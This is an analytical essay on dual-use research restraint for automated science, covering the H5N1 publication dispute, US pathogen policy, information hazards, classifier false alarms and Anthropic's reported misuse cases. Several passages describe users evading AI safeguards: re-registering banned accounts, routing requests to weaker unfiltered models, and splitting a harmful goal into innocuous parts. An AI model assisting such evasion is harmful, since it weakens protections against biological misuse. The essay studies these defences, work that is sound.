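Asilomar dealt with accidents, and its organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Misuse became harder to ignore in 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The same year, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that could kill mice vaccinated against the disease. The Fink report, published in 2004 by a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The committee wanted scientists and journals to govern themselves, with advice from a new national board, which the government then created.

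The board faced its hardest case in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. In December, the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused these experiments until January 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

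In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board changed its mind. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full. Supporters of publication argued that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The government had also found no practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. By then the teams had finished the experiments and many people had read the manuscripts, so withholding the results was far harder than reviewing the plans would have been.

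### US policy since 2012

During the dispute, the US government told its agencies to check the research they funded for risky experiments with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Rules issued in 2014 gave universities similar duties. Later that year, the White House paused funding for new experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause ended in 2017, when a federal panel began reviewing such projects one by one. After the COVID-19 pandemic, the government announced broader rules in May 2024, although the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that they were narrower than an earlier proposal.

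The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace them and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The deadlines for a new policy then passed without one being issued, as Reason (2025) reported.

In July 2026, the U.S. Government finally released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven resemble those in the Fink report, and include helping an agent to spread, resist treatment or infect new hosts. Unlike the 2012 rules, the policy has no fixed list of agents. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency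 can fund it. Researchers must keep checking their work, and if it turns out to fall under the ban, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. On publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls but thinks agencies could apply the new rules too loosely or too strictly. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

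Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to tell universities how to apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's list, with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH. According to the list, research NIH had already flagged remains paused until NIH sets its requirements.

### The case for withholding results

Scientists have good reasons to follow Merton's norm of sharing and publish by default. Other scientists cannot check or build on results they have not seen, and secrecy can hide bad work. Anyone who wants to withhold a result therefore needs a strong reason.

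One reason to decline work or withhold results is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an "information hazard" in 2011. Bostrom distinguished several types. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea that a skilled person could develop without the data. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also be hazardous. A journal that removes the methods from a paper may still give away the idea. Similarly, an AI scientist that refuses a request by explaining that the method would be exceptionally deadly has pointed the user to that method.

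Knowing the type of hazard does not settle whether to publish. Suppose that publishing a result would save 100 lives, but that there is a probability h that it would also help someone to kill a million people. Publishing saves more lives on average only if

h × 1,000,000 < 100

which means that h must be below 1 in 10,000. For an attack unlike any in history, nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, yet those estimates lead to opposite decisions.

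Research can harm people by changing what others believe about them. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considers research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less able than others. Kitcher argues that scientists ought not to do this research if the evidence is likely to be inconclusive, people tend to overrate anything that supports the prejudice, and an unfavourable result would harm the group much more than a favourable one would help it. Under those conditions, the research would probably hurt people who are already badly off. Kitcher nonetheless opposes a legal ban, because it would let bigots say that the authorities were suppressing the truth.

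An automated system with access to genetic and income data could produce hundreds of such analyses on request. Kitcher's argument would be a reason to decline only where all the conditions hold, and judging whether they do takes political as well as statistical knowledge. A system that avoided every comparison between groups would be useless to doctors trying to find out why a disease is more common in one group than another.

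### Objections to restraint

Critics reply that harm is too hard to foresee. The mousepox researchers were not looking for a deadlier virus, and many of the dangers that worried people at Asilomar never appeared. This is a good argument against broad bans, which can halt useful research, as the paused tuberculosis projects show, but it is a weaker argument against all restraint, because some dangers are predictable. Fouchier and Kawaoka, for example, were deliberately testing whether bird flu could spread between mammals. The U.S. Government policy is a reasonable middle position. Its test is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it requires researchers to stop if an unexpected one occurs.

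Another objection is that defending against a disease takes the same knowledge as spreading it. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says shutting down the research covered by the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning the research.

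Defenders often need to know about dangerous research. Health officials, for example, cannot watch for a harmful mutation unless someone tells them which one it is. But those officials are a fairly small group, so this is a better reason to tell them than to tell everyone. Attackers may also be able to use a result sooner than defenders can. A software company can fix a newly published flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes many months at best. In 2012, the government lacked a trusted way to share the details with the right people.

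Scientists also argue that if they do not publish a result, somebody else will. If so, withholding it only delays publication, though even two years could be enough to prepare a vaccine. But every laboratory can excuse itself with this argument, including the one that publishes first. Suppose ten laboratories independently make and assess a discovery that would be better kept secret, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It gives laboratories a reason to decide together, or to defer to a shared review body, rather than decide alone.

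### What automation changes

Dangerous research has usually needed many skilled people, any of whom could object. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected and told Britain about it. An automated laboratory needs fewer skilled people, so fewer are in a position to object. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the worry that AI will help bad actors carry out complex tasks "without conscience". Objectors were never a reliable safeguard, since thousands of Soviet scientists stayed in their jobs, but an AI scientist that never refused anything would remove even that protection.

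Automated systems can work too fast for any review designed around human researchers. The federal body aims to review a project within 90 days, while the agents in *AUTO-PSYCH* could collect the data for an experiment in under an hour. A robotic laboratory might run hundreds of experiments overnight, and if nobody noticed a dangerous result until morning, it would be too late. The system itself needs to recognise warning signs and stop. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, argue that agents are poor at this because developers design language models mainly to solve specific tasks, not to evaluate a plan's long-term consequences.

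Tang and colleagues also describe a "divide and conquer" approach, in which a user asks for innocuous components that together serve a harmful goal. People can fall for this too, but an AI system may answer thousands of small requests without seeing the whole project. Suppose one project in a million is harmful, and that it has five parts, each ten times as common in harmful projects as in others. A system that sees one part should put the chance of harm at about 1 in 100,000, far too low to justify a refusal. If it sees all five, and each is independent evidence, the odds of harm rise to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. That is high enough to ask a person to review the project, but a system that treats each request separately would still estimate the chance of harm at about 1 in 100,000.

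Even the full set of requests may not reveal what the user intends. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic said intent was difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

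The rules also rely on scientists having something to lose. A researcher who breaks the July policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This threat has no effect on an automated scientist, which has no career to lose, but it gives the system's owners a reason to supervise it.

Automation could make some kinds of restraint easier. An AI scientist need not compete for prizes or promotion, and it can record every step for a reviewer to inspect. The 2012 pause in bird flu research took a letter signed by 39 scientists, whereas a developer could halt a line of work in every copy of its system at once. That central control also means a single mistaken setting could allow dangerous work in every copy.

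### Viruses designed by AI

In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI to design viruses that do not exist in nature, and then made them. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known ones. The researchers used a model that had not been trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. These precautions were largely voluntary.

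New viruses of this type might kill bacteria that resist antibiotics, and AI could also design better viral shells for delivering gene therapy. An automated scientist that refused to help would be over-refusing, which means declining legitimate work because it resembles harmful work. But similar methods might eventually produce viruses that infect people. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Pappas that scientists should not extend the work to viruses that infect more complex life without safeguards.

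A virus's host is a clear and useful place to draw the line. An automated scientist could help design viruses that infect only harmful bacteria, but should decline to design ones that infect people, animals or crops unless an outside body has approved the particular project. This line gives only partial protection, because progress with bacterial viruses may make the dangerous work easier. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND says it is unclear whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 pandemic flu, or could work it out from viral genomes in general. If general viral genomes were enough, leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data would offer much less protection.

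US policy covers proposals to make a dangerous agent that someone has designed on a computer, but it generally does not prohibit the design work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. An automated scientist should be stricter than US policy requires and take as much care over designing a dangerous virus as over making one. A working design for a human pathogen is an information hazard as soon as anyone else can read it, and the person who asked for it may have access to a laboratory. There is still a case for the US approach, since a design cannot infect anyone and a ban on computer modelling could stop a lot of useful research.

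The bacterial virus study also shows that a decision to withhold results has to be made before anything is posted online. The researchers posted their paper in September 2025, eleven months before *Science* published it. Their model is open-source, and others have already adapted it to new tasks. If the model had been dangerous, a journal could have done little about it by August 2026. When it is unclear whether research is safe to publish, an automated scientist should not post anything itself, and should hold its results until people have reviewed them. Those reviewers will also need a way to send sensitive details to vaccine developers and health officials without publishing them, which the board lacked in the H5N1 dispute.

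## How is restraint built into scientific systems, and how well does it work?

Human review before publication happens only after the system has done the research. Developers, laboratories and suppliers can intervene earlier. A request may face six safeguards before it becomes a physical experiment: limits on what the model has learned, training to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous text, identity checks, reviews inside the agent, and screening at the laboratory or the company that supplies DNA.

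Tang and colleagues group such measures under three headings:

- *Human regulation*: users need training and a licence, auditors check usage logs, and developers follow ethical standards.
- *Agent alignment*: developers improve the system's judgement and its awareness of risk.
- *Environmental feedback*: somebody oversees how the agent uses its tools, and the agent has to interpret correctly what its actions do in the world.

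This proposal is untested, but it helps explain why a well-behaved model is not enough. If a chemical reaction runs hotter than planned, an agent that misreads the thermometer will continue the experiment even if its values are good.

### What the model learns

The earliest safeguard is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. For example, the developers of the model behind the AI-designed bacterial viruses left out viruses that infect plants and animals. Choosing what to leave out is difficult. Bettelheim and Owens report that experts are concerned about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, but health officials can use the same data. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a compromise proposed by Steph Guerra of RAND, in which legitimate scientists could access the datasets most open to misuse but the general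 public could not.

The advantage of filtering the data is that the gap in the model's knowledge remains when a developer releases the model for anyone to download. The developer's other filters usually run on its own servers, so people who download the model don't get them. However, a data filter affects every user equally, so a vaccine laboratory loses the same knowledge as a terrorist. It also has no effect on what an AI scientist reads while it works, and most AI scientists can search the literature. Bettelheim and Owens cite a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release biological models without even a basic safety assessment.

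Developers of general-purpose models also train them to decline harmful requests. A model trained this way can consider the whole conversation and give partial help, such as explaining how a disease spreads while declining to help make it more contagious. But it has only the text to go on, so it cannot confirm, for example, a user's claim to work at a hospital. Its judgement can also change for bad reasons. In IntegrityBench, anonymous notices about productivity or urgency made models more likely to refuse legitimate research.

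### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate model that reads users' requests, the main model's answers, or both, and blocks anything it considers dangerous. Its main difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| Requests | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
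|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the classifier's 10,094 flags are correct, fewer than 1 in 100, even though the classifier seems accurate. If the developer blocks every flagged request, it refuses about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. By the reasoning about inductive risk, blocking them all is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is more than 105 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. Answering is surely that much worse for a request for help with a pandemic virus, but probably not for a question about a common laboratory toxin. The developer could have people check the flags instead, but at ten minutes each this would take one person about 42 working weeks.

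Over-refusal also affects some users more than others. A classifier built to detect biological weapons will rarely flag a historian's requests but may flag a virologist's every day. If 20,000 of the million requests were about biology and all the false alarms came from those, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% would mean that about half of all biology requests were blocked.

Some evidence comes from *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test called SciSafetyBench. It has 240 risky research tasks from six fields, including biology, chemistry and medicine, divided equally among four kinds of risk. In two of these, the user intends harm, either openly or behind an innocent-sounding request. In the other two, the user means well, but either the research could have bad consequences or the work itself is hazardous.

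Zhu and colleagues' best filter, which combines two classifiers, rejected 208 of the 240 tasks (86.7%). Only 120 of the tasks involve harmful intent, so the filter must have rejected at least 88 of the other 120, or 73%. Some of that work may be too dangerous for anyone to do with an AI's help. But a scientist about to handle something hazardous often needs safety advice, which a refusal doesn't provide.

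The benchmark cannot measure how often the filter would refuse ordinary science, because all 240 tasks are risky. A better test would also include a harmless counterpart to each risky task, as IntegrityBench does.

These results are also from 2025, and some newer models are deliberately stricter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic can no longer say this of its current models, so it has restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions, most notably in Claude Fable 5. The report's case studies describe what the classifiers blocked but not how often they stopped ordinary biologists, which a scientist choosing a model would want to know.

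### Trusted access for vetted scientists

One response to over-refusal is a trusted-access scheme, in which the developer checks a scientist's identity and institution, then allows requests that it would block from the general public. Anthropic already limits some abilities in this way. Owens reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs, but that Anthropic does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model.

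In the classifier example, such a scheme might approve the users behind 90% of the wrongly flagged requests, but also those behind 5 of the 95 harmful requests flagged. The number of legitimate requests refused would then fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, while the number of harmful requests answered would double from 5 to 10. The five extra answers would go to people with credentials, who probably have the training and equipment to act on them.

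An identity check can establish where somebody works but not what the work is ultimately for. Sometimes the scientists don't know either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Vetting may also favour large, well-known institutions over students, small companies and scientists in poorer countries, who would find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

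### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's report gives a rare view of how these safeguards perform with real users. All five cases it describes involved people who got around the company's ban on using Claude in certain countries. Anthropic does not name the institutions or countries because the people are working scientists and the company does not claim that they intended harm.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could help develop vaccines, but it was planned at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, and Anthropic banned the accounts. But the operator of the platform behind them returned within days, and Claude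 later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of research, so the researcher's thousands of messages all went to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

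In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly did not intervene. One user had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus, disable the immune system. Two other users had Claude help study or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly with the stated aim of developing medicines. Anthropic says the classifier allowed the toxin work by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become either drugs or poisons.

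Anthropic concludes that in highly technical areas, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now thinks trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. It also wants to keep enough user data to detect misuse.

The cases are good evidence that classifiers are not enough on their own, but weaker evidence that trusted access would solve the problem. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and several of the projects had state support, so an ordinary credential check might have approved these people. Excluding them would require screening by country or by an institution's military links, which would also shut out many harmless scientists. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research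 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic is also assessing its own safeguards, and it can only report the cases it noticed. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of US biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read the report before publication. In her view, the report gives real-world support to fears that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

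### Checks inside the agent

A classifier on a general-purpose model usually checks one exchange at a time. The developer of an AI scientist can also check its goal, its plan and its record of what it has done so far.

Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, checks whether a research goal is safe. A scientist describes the goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents generates ideas, debates them and ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) lists safety among the system's five default criteria, along with fit to the goal, plausibility, novelty and testability. Google's first account of the system, in February 2025, described two automatic safety reviews. The system screens each goal when the scientist submits it and rejects unsafe ones. It then screens each hypothesis, because a harmless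 goal can still lead to a dangerous idea, and keeps unsafe hypotheses out of the tournament.

Goal screening takes few resources and happens before any research begins. But it depends on an honest description of the goal, and it cannot account for everything the research will find. According to Zhu and colleagues, Co-Scientist has input checks and an ethics review but does not monitor its agents' discussions or tool use.

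This gap matters less while people do the experiments. In one test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and cancer specialists chose five of its top 30 candidates to test in the laboratory. They chose on scientific grounds, but they would presumably have noticed a suggestion to make something dangerous. Gottweis and colleagues hope that Co-Scientist might eventually be connected to an automated laboratory, which would remove this informal check unless somebody designed a replacement.

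SafeScientist, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, has monitors at four points. A prompt monitor passes a request, passes it with a warning or rejects it. Another monitor joins the agents' discussion and raises ethical concerns. A tool monitor checks the settings of laboratory equipment, such as the temperature of a reactor, and an ethics reviewer revises the finished paper. Zhu and colleagues compared SafeScientist with two ordinary AI scientists on 20 biology tasks from their benchmark. They left out the experiments and tested only the literature review and writing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the results:

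| System | Tasks rejected | Overall quality | Safety (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 3.20 | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 3.18 | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without its prompt monitor | 0% | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with a prompt monitor | 90% | 3.50 | 4.83 |

The score of 4.83 comes mostly from rejected tasks, each of which automatically received a 5. The 18 rejections account for 90 of the roughly 96.6 points, so the two tasks that SafeScientist carried out averaged about 3.3, the same as the version with no prompt monitor. The monitor therefore raised the score by refusing tasks, without making the remaining work any safer. The quality score in that row also comes from only two papers.

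The version that attempted every task gives a fairer comparison. Its safety score was 3.30, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary systems. This is a 35% increase, which matches the improvement Zhu and colleagues report in their summary, and its papers were similar in quality to the others. The result is encouraging because it suggests that monitors can improve safety without refusing tasks. However, the instructions for scoring safety were similar in design to those for SafeScientist's own ethics reviewer, so the system may have been revising its papers to suit the scorer. Scores from independent human judges would make the result more convincing.

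The tool monitor made the agent much safer under malicious instructions but helped little, if at all, under ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues wrote 120 tasks for simulated laboratory equipment and measured how often the agent followed the safety rules. The monitor raised that rate from 5.8% to 47.5% when the instructions were malicious, and from 43.3% to 50% when they were ordinary. If each task counted once, the second gain is eight more safe results out of 120, which could easily be chance. Even with the monitor, the agent broke a safety rule in at least half of the tasks under both kinds of instructions, so such a system needs further protection before anyone connects it to real equipment.

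A tool monitor can also miss danger that arises from a combination of steps. For example, closing a vessel and heating a liquid are both routine, but heating a liquid in a closed vessel can burst the vessel. *SciTrace* (2026) adds a check on whole sequences of tool use to SafeScientist and, in tests, measures how many dangerous sequences the original monitor missed. Checking sequences seems the right direction for research agents, because much of the risk in a laboratory comes from the order of the steps.

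Some experts would prefer to avoid the problem by not building agents for this work. Bettelheim and Owens describe the view that the future lies in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which answer a particular scientific question but do not plan and act independently. Using only such systems would remove many of the risks but also give up most of the benefits of automating research.

### Screening at the laboratory

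A biological design can be given a final check when someone tries to make it in a laboratory. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This safeguard works regardless of which AI model, if any, produced the design. But the supplier receives only the sequence and the customer's details, so it may not know what the customer plans to do. Known dangers are also easier to recognise than new ones.

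Automated laboratories complicate this arrangement. On 4 November 2026, *Nature* published a paper on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. Different agents search the literature, choose the chemicals, design the procedure, write code for the instruments and analyse the results. The Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) explains that each instrument comes with a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way for the agents to operate it. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back correctly.

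Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that AutoDNA still relied on people to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals, deal with a few equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, with no experiments on cells or animals. Turner adds that the AutoDNA paper does not show that the system would let a novice do dangerous work.

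Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who told *Nature* that with AutoDNA "you're not in the loop" once the operation is set up, and that it is really important for a person to be in the loop. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person has to authorise and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

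AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it. This can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but a harmful experiment can pass the simulation if its code is correct. James Zou, who wrote a commentary on the paper, therefore distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity and recommends screening proposed experiments before the laboratory carries them out. Turner adds that laboratories should control access and record who authorised each experiment, and that evaluators should test the complete system, including whether its screening detects prohibited experiments.

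Zou's recommendation should be fairly uncontroversial, since a check before each experiment would cost little compared with running the laboratory. The check is particularly important in a laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA can. Such a laboratory doesn't need to order DNA from a supplier that would screen the order, so it should do that screening itself.

Lucks's demand is harder to meet because a person cannot sensibly approve 11,382 operations one by one, and someone who tried would soon stop reading them. Chen's approach is more practical if people approve the experiment as a whole and the system requests approval again before going beyond what they approved, as in research on human subjects.

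### Accidents as well as misuse

Most of these safeguards serve biosecurity, which aims to stop people who want to do harm, rather than biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that work on AI and biology has concentrated on misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents already cause harm, and AI is likely to bring more experiments and more people attempting them. Some of those people will be hobbyists or staff at poorly funded laboratories who lack proper safety training.

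At the same accident rate, more experiments mean more accidents. Suppose one experiment in 10,000 leads to an accident. A team that does 500 experiments a year will have an accident about once every 20 years, while a robotic laboratory that does 500 a day will have one about every 20 days. Robots may well make fewer mistakes than people, because they do not get tired or skip steps. But the robotic laboratory would need an accident rate per experiment about 365 times lower to have as few accidents as the human team.

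Automated laboratories can also fail without anyone noticing. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent equipment failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and ambiguous instructions among the problems of biological experiments. A technician might smell a leak or spot a mislabeled sample, but an agent has only its sensor data, which is why Tang and colleagues' environmental feedback matters in practice.

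GovAI recommends four measures to begin with:

- People who want access to the AI models with the riskiest biological abilities should first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect reports of accidents and near misses that involve AI and biology.
- Insurers, funders and investors should consider a laboratory's biosafety before they support it.
- Self-driving laboratories should have standards for physical containment, along with conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

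Biosafety also has an advantage over most measures against misuse because it does not require anyone to work out a scientist's intentions. Anthropic could not tell whether the bird flu research was meant for weapons, but a biosafety inspector would ask whether the laboratory could contain the virus. That would matter even if the scientist only wanted to prevent a pandemic.

The two aims also support each other. Tracking dangerous samples makes them harder to steal and less likely to be mishandled, and near-miss reports may reveal unauthorised work. But good containment will not stop someone who plans to release a virus. GovAI accepts this, and wants biosafety to be the foundation of a layered defence that still includes specific measures against the worst kinds of misuse.

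Stop conditions are probably the most useful of GovAI's proposals for an automated scientist, because they still work when earlier checks have failed. A laboratory could set them as simple limits, such as a temperature, a pressure or an unexpected change in how fast a microbe grows, and enforce them with equipment that the agent cannot override. This would protect people even during a well-intentioned experiment that had passed every review.

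## Who should decide what automated science studies, and who answers for it?

An automated laboratory could pass every safety check and still spend years on questions that matter to almost nobody. Researchers, funders, companies and governments share the choice of what to study. Automation could leave that choice to fewer people, because one default setting in a popular system may affect what thousands of laboratories study.

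### Kitcher's well-ordered science

Philip Kitcher, the philosopher who argued against some research on disadvantaged groups, also proposed a standard for the whole research agenda. Science is "well-ordered", in Kitcher's sense, if it works on the problems that people representing everyone affected would choose after an informed discussion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* describes the imagined procedure:

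1. People with different preferences learn what research could offer and what others need. They revise their preferences, try to agree, and decide which problems matter and how much.
2. Impartial experts estimate the chance that research would solve each problem.
3. A disinterested arbitrator uses this information to draw up several possible agendas.
4. The group votes for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

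Nobody has to hold these meetings. Kitcher asks only that real science policy should match the decisions they would produce.

As a simplified example, suppose the group thinks a new malaria drug would be worth ten times as much as a better sunscreen. The experts give the malaria project a 20% chance of success and the sunscreen project 80%. Multiplying value by probability gives 2 for malaria and 0.8 for sunscreen, so the malaria project ranks first even though it will probably fail. A company might choose the sunscreen, because the people who most need the malaria drug cannot pay much for it.

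Kitcher rejects the simpler method of leaving the choice to experts, because which truths are significant is a question of values, on which nobody is an expert. He also rejects an ordinary vote, because voters may not know what science can achieve or may ignore other people's needs.

The main objection is that nobody can tell what the imagined group would decide. *Well-Ordered Science’s Basic Problem* (2022) argues that the ideal therefore gives policymakers no standard they can identify and apply. Kitcher has replied that critics confuse the ideal with the means of reaching it. *Kitcher on well-ordered science* raises a separate objection, that neither Kitcher's arguments nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify the ideal. One reason to agree is that an imaginary vote, unlike a real one, gives people no power over those who govern them. Basic research is another difficulty, because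 its value depends partly on what people happen to be curious about, and a discussion of social needs won't settle whether to study black holes or beetles.

*Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* argues that the ideal is a poor guide for today's commercial research because it takes too little account of how the organisation of science has changed. This is a serious problem for automated science because private companies own many of the most capable systems and have no duty to follow an imaginary vote.

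The ideal is still useful for spotting gross neglect, such as automated laboratories testing thousands of cosmetics and no malaria drugs, though it cannot rank two sensible cancer programmes. It also suggests a way to divide the work, in which machines help to estimate the chances of success and draft possible agendas, while people set the priorities and vote.

### The case for leaving it to scientists

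Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, defends the opposite view, that scientists should choose their own problems. Polanyi compares them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle together. They work fastest in sight of one another, because each piece someone fits shows the others what to try next. A supervisor who planned every move would only slow them down. *The Republic of Science* also likens this process to a market in which published results serve as prices, except that professional standards, not money, motivate the scientists.

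Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, connects this argument with Polanyi's warnings about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, where the state threatened academic freedom. Hartl also takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously, but thinks Polanyi's main conclusions need moderating.

Some mathematicians fear that AI companies will take over their agenda. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a group of researchers published in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, warns that mathematicians may come to prioritise questions because AI can work on them, not because experts think they are important. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, explains that the declaration is meant to affirm that mathematics flourishes independently of the commercial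 AI market. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed the declaration by 11 June.

Polanyi's argument is strongest for research whose uses nobody can foresee. It is weaker for medicine, where patients have an obvious claim to be heard, and weaker still for automated science. The jigsaw method works because many people see the puzzle differently. If most laboratories rely on copies of a few models, they may all choose the same problems.

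### Does AI narrow research?

The largest study of this question is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI, then applied the model to 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

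Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and began leading projects 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. To see whether science as a whole also benefited, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured what they call knowledge extent:

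KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here c is the centre of the batch, pᵢ is the position of each paper, and KE is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. One very unusual paper could change KE a lot, but AI research was also more concentrated by a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread across topics. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

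They found that scientists tend to use AI where data are plentiful, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. Scientists could therefore neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce. If AI helps scientists' careers but narrows the field, individual scientists have little reason to use it less, so funders would have to correct the imbalance.

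The study does not show that AI caused the narrowing. The narrowing is also modest, and most of the papers used older methods such as image classifiers, which people applied to questions they had already chosen. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields the five most common topics make up a share of AI-based work that is 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel papers. Both could be right, because a set of papers can combine ideas in new ways and still cover few topics.

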